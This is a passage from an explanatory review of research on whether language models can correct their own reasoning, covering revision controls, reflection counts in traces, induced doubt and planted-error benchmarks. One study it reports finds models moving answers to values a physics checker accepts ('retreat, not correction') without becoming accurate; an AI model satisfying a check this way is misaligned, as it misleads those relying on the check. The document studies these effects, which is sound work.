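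Format recovery could still include some real corrections, since nobody knows what an unreadable answer would have been. To test this, the researchers kept the model's text from before and after revision and made the model add an answer to each, allowing only valid option letters as the next token. This made every answer readable, and the gain fell from 14.5 points to 5.3. Across the eight combinations of model and test with many unreadable answers, the procedure closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the content change. The rest of the gap may come from real corrections or from asking for an answer again.

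Unreadable answers can also make revision look harmful. With prompts that often led to cut-off answers, Qwen3.5-4B's score on GSM8K fell 6.8 points after revision, and format problems accounted for 6.5 of those points. With better prompts, its score rose 1.0 point. Negative results from revision experiments therefore need as much scrutiny as positive ones.

Changes in content also affected some scores. On TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 3.3 points, and 3.0 of them came from changed content. The two smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, often changed readable answers, and in five of six tests the changes did more harm than good. The largest gain, 27.5 points for Tencent's Hy3 on MMLU, came entirely from format, but the content estimate covers only the 51% of answer pairs that were readable both times.

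### Repeating the original failure

Researchers can also test revision on tasks without a single correct answer by checking whether the new attempt avoids the old fault. In the trick-question experiment described earlier, Weatherhead and colleagues found that 85.4% of failed second attempts failed in the same category as the first attempt.

Some of that repetition would occur by chance, since a few categories accounted for most failures. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated the chance rate at 74.7% by shuffling the failure categories within each combination of task and strategy. The models repeated their original failure about 11 percentage points more often than that. If they had used their own diagnoses to avoid the fault, the rate should have been below chance.

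In one example, OpenAI's o4-mini had to find trick questions that were not already in the Cognitive Reflection Test. Although it could repeat this rule, it chose a riddle about lily pads, wrongly stating that the riddle was not in the test, and chose it again on the second attempt for the same reason.

The experiment also included a plain retry, in which the models replaced the failed questions. This did about as well as giving them their own keywords or step-by-step instructions for improvement. Having them explain the failure first raised the score by about one more question on average, but the difference was not statistically significant for six of the eight models. Much of the improvement therefore came from having another attempt. The score could not fall, since only failed questions went back to the models.

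### Controls for a revision experiment

These results suggest four controls:

1. **A neutral retry.** The model gets another attempt without a request to find errors or any hint that its answer is wrong. One version should hide the first answer, to measure re-solving, and another should show it, to measure the effect of the review instructions. If the model always picks the most probable next token, repeating an identical prompt will usually return the same answer, so fresh attempts need some randomness.
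2. **Equal computation.** The comparison gets as many model calls and as much text as the revision procedure. Otherwise a longer second attempt can look like a successful check.
3. **A separate count of unreadable answers.** Researchers report this count before and after revision, and where it is high they extract answers again from the same text.
4. **No access to the reference answer.** The procedure reviews right and wrong answers alike, and uses the answer key only for the final score. The key must not decide which answers to revise, when to stop or which version to keep.

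In *Physics as the label for measuring and correcting materials reasoning* (September 2026), Kurban, Khanbayov and Kurban had models read X-ray diffraction patterns and Raman spectra and state the position of a peak. A program checked each answer against the physical data. If the answer was inconsistent with the data, the program reported the violation to the model and allowed up to two revisions.

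With this feedback, the share of consistent claims rose for all four models, from 37.3% to 63.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 33.8% to 43.9% for the weakest model. No consistent claim became inconsistent, which is unsurprising because the program sends back only violations.

The controls removed that feedback. When told only to double-check their answers, the models fixed 29 claims and made 34 worse, and consistency went from 34.9% to 33.9%. When given a general request to reconsider, with the same amount of computation, they fixed 15 and made 24 worse. Neither change was statistically significant. Kurban and colleagues also drew three independent answers to each question. Picking one at random gave 36.3% consistency, and letting the program pick the best gave 41.9%. The models' own review did not measurably improve consistency, so the improvement evidently came from the program's feedback.

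After revision, only 29.8% of the diffraction claims and 9.9% of the spectra claims were accurate. Part of the difference between consistency and accuracy arose because the accuracy test was stricter (for diffraction, it allowed an error of 0.1° from the true peak, while the consistency check had a tolerance of 0.5°). Kurban and colleagues still conclude that most of the gain was "retreat, not correction", meaning that the models usually moved to a value the program would accept, and much less often to the right one.

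## Counting what reflections do inside a trace

In revision experiments, researchers ask the model to review its answer. Reasoning models often do this unprompted, and their traces show the candidate answers they reach along the way. Researchers can therefore collect thousands of traces and count how often a reflection turns a wrong answer into a right one. This method avoids a second prompt that could hint at an error, but researchers can't control when a model reflects, which makes the counts hard to interpret.

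### What follows a candidate answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, ranging from 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, read each problem with its trace and listed as candidate answers the lines that stated an answer or left only a trivial last step. A separate program compared each candidate with the reference answer, so gpt-oss-120b did not have to solve the problems or judge the answers. People checked 426 of the listed candidates and accepted 94%, but this check would not reveal candidates the model had missed.

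Everything between one candidate and the next counts as a reflection. There are five types, depending on whether the candidates before and after it are correct:

| Before and after | What happens to the answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | It stays right | Confirmatory |
| Wrong, then the same wrong answer | The error survives | Confirmatory |
| Wrong, then right | The error disappears | Corrective |
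| Wrong, then a different wrong answer | One error replaces another | Neither |
| Right, then wrong | A right answer is lost | Neither |

Over 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, and corrective ones mostly made up less than 2%. The text after the first candidate answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first candidates. Kang and colleagues conclude that reflections mainly reaffirm an answer the model already has.

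That is a fair description of the traces, but it is weaker evidence about the quality of the checking than it seems, because a check that rightly confirms a correct answer also counts as "no change". Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 problems right at first, and each trace contains four candidate answers, about the average in the human check. That makes three reflections per trace, or 300 in total. A perfect checker would correct all 10 errors at the first opportunity and then confirm the right answer every time, so 10 of its reflections (3.3%) would be corrective and 290 confirmatory. A model whose checks are empty would produce 300 confirmatory reflections. The two models look almost the same in such a count, although the first ends with 100 right answers and the second with 90.

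The change in accuracy separates them better, but it also depends on how many errors there were to fix. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as it produced a candidate answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9% and its traces became about 30% shorter. If 80.9% is the accuracy of the first candidates, 19.1% of them were wrong, and the reflections must have fixed at least about a fifth of those. On the easiest of the five sets, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, so by the same reasoning reflection fixed more than half of the errors. These shares are probably somewhat too high, because a small model decided when to stop and may sometimes have cut a trace off before it reached a real answer.

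The stopping experiment shows by intervention that the reflections contribute something, but it doesn't show how. Resampling can also turn a wrong answer into a right one, so the count would put two of the four baker traces, the careful repair and the lucky second attempt, in the same category. It would record nothing for the silent repair, where 33 is the only candidate. It would also miss the correction if a model wrote 170, corrected it to 180 and only then subtracted, because everything before the first candidate counts as ordinary reasoning.

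This last gap may matter most on hard problems. On the AIME competitions, the models reached their first candidate answer later than on easier sets and produced fewer candidates. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty, since the models re-examine easy answers most. But a model may also check its intermediate steps more on a hard problem, and the count doesn't include those checks.

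### Does training on reflections teach correction?

Models improve when they train on traces full of reflections, which is puzzling if reflections rarely change an answer. Kang and colleagues took traces in which the correct answer appeared more than six times as a candidate, and cut them after each of the first six candidates. The model that had written the trace then added a final answer, which differed from the candidate at the cut in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

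Researchers trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on sets of reasoning traces with different amounts of reflection, using the same number of training tokens for each set. Averaged over the two models, training on the traces with the most reflection gave 4.05 points higher accuracy than training on those with the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and reflection after the first answer accounted for only 0.3, although the models wrote 5,636 more tokens of it per problem. One possible explanation for the better first answers is that reflections in the training traces show a model several ways to solve the same problem.

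The models had little chance to learn correction from this material, because even the shortest versions end in a right answer, which the later reflections mostly confirm. To address this, Kang and colleagues took about 6,000 problems for which they had both a trace that included a correction and one in which every candidate was right. They built five training sets in which the share of correcting traces ranged from none to all. As that share rose, the chance that a wrong candidate would be followed by a right one showed no upward trend, staying between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen. Imitating text that contains corrections evidently did not teach these small models to correct.

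Reinforcement learning gave similar results. It raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflections by 0.1 points in a 7-billion-parameter model. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from better first answers. Models with better first answers have fewer and probably harder errors left to fix, however, so a constant contribution from reflections can hide a slight improvement in the ability to correct errors.

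### Shifts of strategy

A model may also abandon its method partway through a trace, as R1-Zero seemed to do in its "aha moment". d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for such shifts in over a million traces. They trained small models with GRPO and sampled answers at regular checkpoints. Qwen2.5-1.5B produced 723,200 traces on mathematics, cryptic crossword clues, and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the solver slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B each produced 160,000 mathematics traces.

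A trace contains a shift if it has a cue such as "wait" and a material revision of the plan. A keyword filter searched for the cue, and GPT-4o judged whether a revision followed. An "aha" event has a stricter definition, which applies to one problem at one checkpoint:

1. At every earlier checkpoint, the model's accuracy on the problem was below a low threshold.
2. At every earlier checkpoint, shifts on the problem were rare.
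3. At the present checkpoint, P(correct | shift) − P(correct) exceeds a threshold, so that traces with a shift do better than the model's traces on that problem in general.

Such events were very rare, making up between 0.05% and 0.57% of all pairs of problem and checkpoint with the thresholds that a search selected for mathematics. The definition makes them rare, because a problem drops out for good once the model has solved it often enough by other means. The definition is also sensitive to chance, since the model made only eight attempts per problem at each checkpoint. In one published example, the only attempt that contained a shift was also the only correct one, which gives the shift a "gain" of 87.5 points.

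Ordinary shifts occurred in 6.31% of all traces. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, traces with a shift were correct 2.57% of the time and traces without one 16.44% of the time, which makes shifts look disastrous. The breakdown by task changes the picture:

| Task | Traces | Traces with a shift | Correct with a shift | Correct without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 320,000 | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Crosswords | 83,200 | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
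| Rush Hour | 320,000 | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All three | 723,200 | 7.6% | 2.57% | 16.44% |

About 83% of the shifts come from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solves whether it shifts or not. The pooled figure of 2.57% therefore mostly reflects how often the model shifts on a task it can't do. In mathematics the gap is real and large. In crosswords, one table puts shifted traces ahead, but another table in the same paper, for the same number of traces, puts them 6.2 points behind, so the crossword result is best left aside.

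Several features of the setup limit what can be concluded from the mathematics gap. The prompt set a 750-token limit, which leaves little room to start again after a wrong turn. The model was also instructed to repeat its steps if it spotted an error, so the checking was at least partly prompted. The human annotators, whose labels were used to validate GPT-4o's, were instructed not to count small arithmetic fixes, so the baker's repaired multiplication would not be a shift. The study covers changes of plan, which are only one kind of self-correction.

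d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1, to see whether the pattern holds for a large reasoning model, but they give two different shift rates for it. The main text says that shifts occurred in 0.00% to 0.25% of its traces on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The appendix says 4.70% to 5.17%. The higher range is probably the right one, because the appendix lists the counts behind it (188 of 4,000 traces at the lowest temperature, for example) and a summary table gives 4.96%. On those figures, R1 was correct in 17% to 25% of traces with a shift and 53% to 56% of the others.

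These accuracies are surprisingly low for R1. In tests by Kang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, solved 97.4% of a problem set with the same name, using an average of 5,755 tokens per problem. The 750-token limit or the strict answer matching may have lowered R1's scores. Either way, these traces are a poor guide to how R1 reflects when it can use more tokens.

### Keywords and judges

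Any count of reflections also depends on how they are detected. Keyword counts are easy to run, and DeepSeek-AI used one for R1-Zero, but they include every "wait" that doesn't change the reasoning. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared their detectors on mathematics traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Traces with any cue word were 4.0 points less accurate than the rest. The gap was 13.9 points for traces where GPT-4o confirmed a change of plan, and 27.9 points for those with strict "aha" events. Reflection in the same traces can therefore look nearly harmless or very harmful, depending on the detector. The shift rates in this comparison are also much lower than those in the main analysis at the same temperature (0.3% against 2.2% for GPT-4o's labels), which the paper does not explain.

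Human readers don't provide a firm standard either, because they apparently disagree about what a change of thinking is, even with written rules and examples. On 20 test traces, GPT-4o agreed well with the annotators' majority vote (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), but pairs of annotators averaged only 0.42.

### Why doubt goes with failure

The main weakness of these studies is that doubt tends to arise when work is going badly, which is a separate problem from how the reflections are labeled. Just as fires are more common in houses where a smoke detector sounds, though the detector doesn't start them, a low success rate after doubt doesn't show that doubting does harm.

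Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a single problem. Its work is on track in 800 of them and has gone wrong in 200. The model expresses doubt about its work in 5% of the on-track attempts, where this changes nothing, and in 60% of the others, where it raises the chance of success from 10% to 30%.

| State of the work | Doubt? | Attempts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| On track | No | 760 | 722 |
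| On track | Yes | 40 | 38 |
| Wrong turn | No | 80 | 8 |
| Wrong turn | Yes | 120 | 36 |

In this invented case, attempts with doubt succeed 74 times in 160 (46%), and attempts without it succeed 730 times in 840 (87%). The success rate is 41 points lower with doubt, even though doubt causes no failures and makes 24 attempts succeed that would otherwise have failed.

Hard questions produce both more doubt and more failures, so researchers can remove this part of the association by comparing traces of the same question. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro made this comparison statistically, the gap in mathematics shrank from 18.4 points to 8.3, which suggests that much of the apparent harm came from the mix of questions.

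Wrong turns could still account for all of the remaining 8.3 points. All 1,000 attempts in the example are at one problem, so comparing attempts within that problem doesn't change the 41-point gap. The model takes a wrong turn in some attempts but not others, and it doubts in the ones that go wrong.

One could try to compare traces in which the model is struggling to the same degree. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro sorted their traces by entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and so how uncertain it is. Among the most uncertain fifth of the mathematics traces, those with a shift were 7.4 points less accurate than those without one, compared with 22.9 points among the rest. This fits the idea that shifts are partly a symptom of struggling, since a shift does less to distinguish the struggling traces in a group where most are struggling. But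 shifts in mathematics were less common in uncertain traces, so entropy averaged over a whole trace is not a simple measure of how much the model is struggling. The model's internal confidence at the moment of doubt would be more informative.

### The behaviours that training amplifies

Self-correction looks better when more kinds of revision are counted. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) analysed 15,282 traces from 15 open models, some of which also handle images. It compared models trained to reason at length with ordinary instruction-following models, mostly from the same families. GPT-4o marked nine behaviours as present or absent in each trace. Self-correction here means revising any earlier step or claim, so the baker's repair would count.

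For each behaviour they calculated its "lift":

lift = P(correct | behaviour present) − P(correct | behaviour absent)

To control for difficulty, they also had Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times and compared its eight traces for each problem. The table shows four of the nine behaviours. The lifts are for text-only models, and the last column is for the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B.

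| Behaviour | Share of traces, reasoning models | Share of traces, comparison models | Lift (points) | Difference within a problem (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Testing hypotheses | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 | +0.6 |
| Calibrated confidence | 66.1% (mathematics) | 67.9% (mathematics) | +79.6 | +30.5 |

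Reasoning models showed the first three behaviours far more often, but the fourth, calibrated confidence (certainty that matches the strength of the reasoning), had by far the largest lift. Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that the behaviours training amplifies most are not the ones that best predict a correct answer.

The top of the ranking deserves some suspicion because GPT-4o saw the reference answer while it labelled the traces. Knowing the answer makes it easy to call a confident trace overconfident when it ends wrong and justified when it ends right. Text-only models were correct in 99.6% of the traces marked as calibrated, so the label comes close to restating the score. Nyandwi and colleagues reply that calibration was rare in lucky guesses, where the answer is right but the reasoning is not, but GPT-4o also decided which answers were lucky guesses.

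Across all text-only traces, those that expressed uncertainty were 13.9 points less accurate than those that did not. The difference disappeared among repeated answers by one reasoning model to the same problem. The two analyses cover different sets of models, but the obvious explanation is that models express doubt more often on problems they are likely to fail.

For self-correction, the within-problem result is 26.7 points better, whereas d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found it 8.3 points worse. The studies disagree less than this suggests, because they measured different things. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro counted changes of plan in small models limited to 750 tokens, while the other study counted revisions of any step in a reasoning model that could use thousands. A model that has to change its plan probably has a more serious problem than one that has made a multiplication error, and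 a longer trace gives it more room to recover. GPT-4o, the judge, also knew the answer and may have been readier to call a revision a correction when it led to the right result, which would have made self-correction look more effective.

Nyandwi and colleagues are careful about claiming causation, pointing out that their comparison controls for the difficulty of the question but not for how well a trace is already going. This can make a behaviour look more or less helpful than it is. Calibrated confidence, for example, may look helpful only because it appears when a trace is already going well.

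They compare more similar traces when they look only at the 4,778 in which GPT-4o found at least one reasoning failure. This group is more relevant than the whole collection because a model can correct only what has gone wrong. Within it, traces with self-correction reached the right answer 39 percentage points more often than traces without it. But "at least one failure" covers both a skipped step and a hopeless misreading, and models may correct themselves mainly after the milder failures.

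The lift from self-correction also shrank with model size. On a test of mathematics with images, it was 30.0 points for a 2-billion-parameter reasoning model and 5.9 points for a 32-billion-parameter one, although the larger model still corrected itself in 61.3% of its responses. This doesn't necessarily mean that its corrections were worse, because if a model can usually solve the problem anyway, its traces will tend to succeed with or without a correction.

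In sampled traces from reasoning models, the four behaviours in the table first appeared, on average, 27% to 35% of the way through, while the model settled on an answer at 79% to 94%. If self-correction usually starts that early, a count that begins at the first candidate answer leaves out much of it. Kang and colleagues may therefore have measured the least productive part of the checking.

### Making a model doubt

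Experimenters can add doubt to test whether it helps, a question that observation can't settle. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro asked the model each question a second time and appended a sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider". Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% in mathematics and by less than half a percentage point on crosswords.

They compared this second pass only with the first and report no plain retry without the sentence, so the request to reconsider may not have caused any of the gain. In mathematics, 50,574 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong, about 23% of each group. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro argue that random flipping can't explain gains this much larger than the losses. The gains do show that the second attempts were better on average, but, as with system B, the figures don't show that the model could tell which answers to change.

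The effect did not carry over reliably to other models. On partial samples, the same procedure raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 55.1% to 61.1% but lowered Llama 3.1-8B's from 44.2% to 40.0%. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro recommend triggering reconsideration when a model is uncertain, because Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 15.4 points on its most uncertain fifth of mathematics answers and 5.8 on the rest. However, the uncertain answers started at 19.7% accuracy, against 35.9% for the rest, which left more room to improve. After controlling for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, uncertainty no longer predicted success on the second pass in the full mathematics data, though it did in a smaller test with three other reminders.

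Nyandwi and colleagues instead changed the instructions before the model began. When they told Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2% on MATH-500 and from 58.4% to 46.3% on a harder set of mathematics questions. When they told it to match its confidence to the evidence, use the right domain knowledge and pay attention to missing information, those scores rose to 90.6% and 62.0%.

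This is an intervention, so the difficulty of the problems can't explain the drop. It shows that adding expressions of doubt doesn't make a model more accurate. But each prompt changed several things at once, and a model that doubts every step does so whether or not the step is right. That is different from doubting mainly where it has made a mistake. To test whether a model does this, researchers need to know where the mistakes are.

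## Planting errors to see whether they are caught

To find out whether a model doubts mainly where something is wrong, researchers can put the mistake there themselves. With the baker's sum, error injection works like this:

1. Researchers start from a correct partial solution, "12 × 15 = 180".
2. They change one value, so that it reads "12 × 15 = 170", and place the text at the start of the model's own response.
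3. The model continues as if it had written the text itself.
4. Researchers score detection (does the model object to 170?) and repair (does it reach 33?) separately.
5. They repeat the test with 180 left in place. Any objection to 180 is a false alarm, and the share of right answers shows how often the model solves the sum when nothing is wrong.

The last step, which Kou and colleagues included in their study of "wait", makes the experiment a test of discrimination. Researchers also change numbers to see whether the answer depends on a particular step, but they use error injection to see whether the model notices the change.

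### The same error in two places

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may be unable to recognise it, or may be able to recognise it but fail to. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these cases by putting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's response. A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, in which markers show who wrote each part.

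The benchmark has three levels. The easiest has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3. The second has 1,313 word problems from GSM8K, with a mistake that GPT-4.1 introduced into each solution. The third has 448 harder mathematics problems with errors that language models had really made. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response / accuracy with the error in the user's message),

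where accuracy is the share of cases that end in the right answer. A blind spot of 0 means that the position makes no difference, and 1 means that the model never recovers from the error in its own response.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models that had no reasoning training or had their reasoning mode off. The table shows the models' average accuracy, including when Tsui added "Wait" after the error.

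| Task | Error in user's message | Error in model's response | Model's response plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Word problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The averages combine very different results from individual models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own response, while Qwen3-14B recovered from 0.4%.

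Tsui concludes that the models often have the knowledge to correct an error but don't use it. The effect of "Wait" supports this, because the word doesn't indicate where the error is, yet it reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. But part of the blind spot may reflect whether the model goes on writing at all. When the error is in a user's message, the model must write a reply, and it may solve the problem afresh. When the error is in its own response, it can stop after "The answer is 3", as it does in Tsui's example. "Wait" makes stopping less likely. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote a text from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

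Both positions contain an error, so the blind spot doesn't measure false alarms. A model that objected to everything and solved every problem again could have no blind spot. "Wait" may also do harm when it follows a right answer, as a similar cue did in d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's second-pass experiment.

In two models, Tsui also calculated the average difference between the activations when an error was in the model's own response and when it was in the user's message. Subtracting this difference while the model processed an error in its own response raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the word problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, whereas a random change of the same size left it at 1.9%. The model's representation of whose turn it is therefore affects whether it corrects the error. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so the word seems to work in some other way.

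### What training changes

Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and some had a negative one, meaning they recovered more often from errors in their own responses than from errors in the user's message. Averaged over the three levels, DeepSeek-V3 recovered from 56.7% of the errors in its own response, and from 90.2% when "Wait" was added. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek-AI built from the same base model with reinforcement learning, recovered from 90.8% without it. Qwen3-32B's recovery rate rose from 4.5% to 89.4% when Tsui switched on its reasoning mode.

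The results don't show that reinforcement learning is needed to reduce the blind spot. DeepSeek-AI trained two Llama models only to imitate reasoning traces, and their blind spots were on average 84.1% smaller than those of the models they were compared with. Tsui also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 short reasoning traces, over 98% of them about subjects other than mathematics. When the model's own response to a word problem contained an error, its accuracy rose from 1.9% before this training to 36.3% after it. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data that consists mostly of polished answers and rarely shows anyone making and correcting a mistake.

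The training reduced the blind spot by 76.0%, but this figure slightly overstates the improvement in self-correction. On two of the three levels, the model also became worse at correcting errors in the user's message (from 65.2% to 55.6% on word problems), which shrinks the blind spot even if self-correction doesn't improve.

This result seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding that adding corrections to the training traces did not help the same Llama model repair its own wrong candidates. But all of their training sets were reasoning traces, and the model may have learned to re-examine its work even from the set without corrections. It may also be easier for a model to learn to recover from planted errors than from its own.

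### Naming the false claim

Tsui measured self-correction by the model's final answer. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) used a stricter measure that required the model to explicitly identify the planted claim as wrong and reject it. Another language model judged whether it had done so.

In one experiment, researchers planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a block of text labelled as the model's own thoughts, and asked the model to audit its reasoning. In the other conditions, they kept the request the same but added an exact copy of the claim, labelled as a user message, a calculator's output, or an entry in the system's memory. With the best label, the share of explicit corrections rose significantly, by 23 to 93 percentage points, in 10 of 12 combinations of model and problem type, each tested on 30 problems.

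Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so Chen and colleagues added the second copy to the model's thoughts. On arithmetic problems, this raised Qwen2.5-72B's rate only from 16.7% to 23.3%, while a copy labelled as memory raised it to 70.0%. The label evidently matters, and so does its wording, because replacing "memory" with a nonsense word gave a rate of only 30.0%.

For two large models, Chen and colleagues also checked the final answers on the arithmetic problems. Here are some of the results as counts out of 30:

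| Model | Where the claim appears | Names and rejects the claim | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Own thoughts only | 5 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Also as memory | 21 | 24 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Own thoughts only | 0 | 21 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Also as calculator output | 1 | 26 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Also as memory | 26 | 17 |

When the claim appeared only in their own thoughts, the models reached the right answer in 70% to 77% of trials but met the strict criterion in 0% to 17%. At least 18 of Qwen's right answers and all 21 of Llama's came without an explicit rejection of the claim. Chen and colleagues call this silent re-derivation, which resembles the baker's silent repair.

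Llama also sometimes identified the false claim and still ended up wrong. With the claim labelled as memory, it rejected the claim 26 times but reached the right answer only 17 times, so this happened in at least nine trials. The labels greatly changed how often the false claim was explicitly flagged, but none of the changes in final accuracy was statistically significant.

However, a model that gives the right answer without flagging the planted error may not have noticed it. Chen and colleagues inserted the false claim after a stretch of the model's own unaltered reasoning, so the model may have relied on that reasoning and ignored the claim, or solved the problem again. Counting correct final answers can therefore overstate how often a model detects errors, although counting only explicit flags can miss errors it repairs without comment.

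The figure of 70% to 77% isn't a general rate of silent re-derivation either, because Chen and colleagues kept only problems on which the model had already failed to correct the claim without a request to audit. That selection favours silent responses. In a separate test on problems that Qwen had solved correctly, the model adopted a false claim planted in its own thoughts 83.3% of the time, but adopted the same claim at most 3.3% of the time when it appeared under another label.

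Every planted claim was false, as in Tsui's benchmark, so relabelling may make a model more willing to reject any claim it is shown, including correct ones. Chen and colleagues name testing this as the natural next experiment. Reasoning models again needed less help, though this varied by model. DeepSeek-R1 identified and rejected the false claim in all 57 of its trials, while Qwen3-30B in reasoning mode did so in 53.3% of its trials without relabelling.

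### Right answers with bad arguments

Planted errors usually change the final answer. A model can then detect that something is wrong by solving the problem itself and comparing the results, without examining any step. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, closed off this route with a dataset of 1,001 mathematics solutions that have valid answers but invalid reasoning. They introduced four kinds of flaw:

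- **Missing premise:** the question lacks a fact that the solution uses.
- **Shuffled reasoning:** the steps are in the wrong order.
- **Missing reasoning:** the solution lacks an essential step.
- **Circular reasoning:** the solution asserts the answer in impressive language without deriving it.

Models graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as detecting the flaw. As controls, they also graded 861 sound solutions and 861 solutions with both bad reasoning and a wrong answer. The sound solutions provide the false-alarm rate that the two previous experiments lack.

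All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems and flagged at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. When the answer was right but the reasoning was bad, detection fell to 25.2% for OpenAI's o1, 51.6% for GPT-5 and 83.4% for Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine. The models wrongly flagged only 3.4% to 9.5% of sound solutions, so they were not simply flagging everything.

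Sun and colleagues gave a similar task to 195 people, using easier problems from GSM8K. The participants solved 80.8% of the problems and detected 74.5% of the flawed solutions that had right answers, a much smaller gap than the models showed. But they also wrongly flagged 16.9% of the sound solutions, so some of their detections may reflect a general tendency to find fault. Their detection rate was about 58 percentage points higher than their false-alarm rate. For Claude Fable 5, the difference was at least 74 points, on a set that included harder problems.

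Sun and colleagues attribute the models' failures to an "answer confirmation bias", in which a model solves the problem, sees that the answer matches its own, and then overlooks or excuses the flaw. Another model classified the graders' reasoning, and its labels fit this account, but they agreed with manual labels in only 74% of the cases checked.

They also tested this by changing the final answer. They took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted, raised the answer by one, and left the reasoning unchanged. Between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the model. Replacing only the internal activations at the answer flipped 52.2% to 85.6%. The answer clearly influences the verdict, but changing it also introduces a second flaw, because the answer no longer follows from the steps. A model that can spot a wrong answer but not a missing step would change its verdict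 even if the right answer had never biased its judgement of the reasoning.

Some of the flaws are also debatable. Every written solution leaves something out, and the grading instructions contain no example of a missing step. The models did worst on solutions with missing steps, and people were close to chance. One "circular" solution answers a problem in which Jeff has twice as many toy cars as trucks and 60 vehicles in total. It surrounds the answer with invented principles, but it also describes 20 as the number that, when doubled for the cars, completes the set of 60. GPT-6 Astra turned that sentence into the equation t + 2t = 60 and gave the solution full marks. Sun and colleagues count the equation as an invented justification, but it could also be a generous reading of a badly written argument.

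Even with a more lenient standard, accepting an answer is different from checking the argument for it. A model verifying its own work may confirm the result by solving the problem again, which is an efficient way to check an answer, and still be unable to tell whether its reasoning supports the result. This kind of check may be good enough for a word problem, but it isn't for a proof.

### Planted errors and a model's own

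The main objection to error injection is that planted errors differ from the ones a model makes itself. A model may almost never write 1 + 1 = 3, so it may notice that error partly because the text is improbable. Its own errors may lack this signal, since they were probable enough for it to write. It also checks them with the same knowledge and habits that produced them, so it may make the same mistake twice. Althoubi's finding that a model's independent wrong answers often agree gives this some support.

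Tsui tested this by showing small models their own uncorrected errors in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, corrected 89.5% of the planted word-problem errors in a user's message but 6.4% of its own errors from ProcessBench, a collection of model-written mathematics solutions with annotated mistakes.

This comparison exaggerates the difference, because many of the ProcessBench problems are much harder. The rate was 12.5% without the benchmark's two hardest sources. The sample also leaves out any errors that the model corrected while writing. Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. However, some of the successes may have been lucky second attempts, and ruling this out would require a comparison with plain retries.

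In *Med-REFL*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of error to evaluate a method for training medical models to reflect. In one test, models had to continue from flawed steps. One set of 500 came from Llama-3.1-8B's own attempts, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote another 500 to mislead the models. Reflection training raised the accuracy of two models by 3 to 11 percentage points across the two sets.

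In the other test, they took wrong answers to medical exam questions and added a sentence beginning "Wait!" that told the model to rethink. They then calculated two rates:

- **Divergence rate:** the share of wrong answers that the model changes.
- **Correction success rate:** the share of those changes that produce the right answer.

Multiplying the divergence rate by the success rate gives the share of all wrong answers that the model corrects. For Huatuo-o1, a medical reasoning model, training raised the divergence rate from 9.5% to 14.2% and the success rate from 12.7% to 21.5%. The share of wrong answers it corrected therefore rose from 1.2% to about 3.1%.

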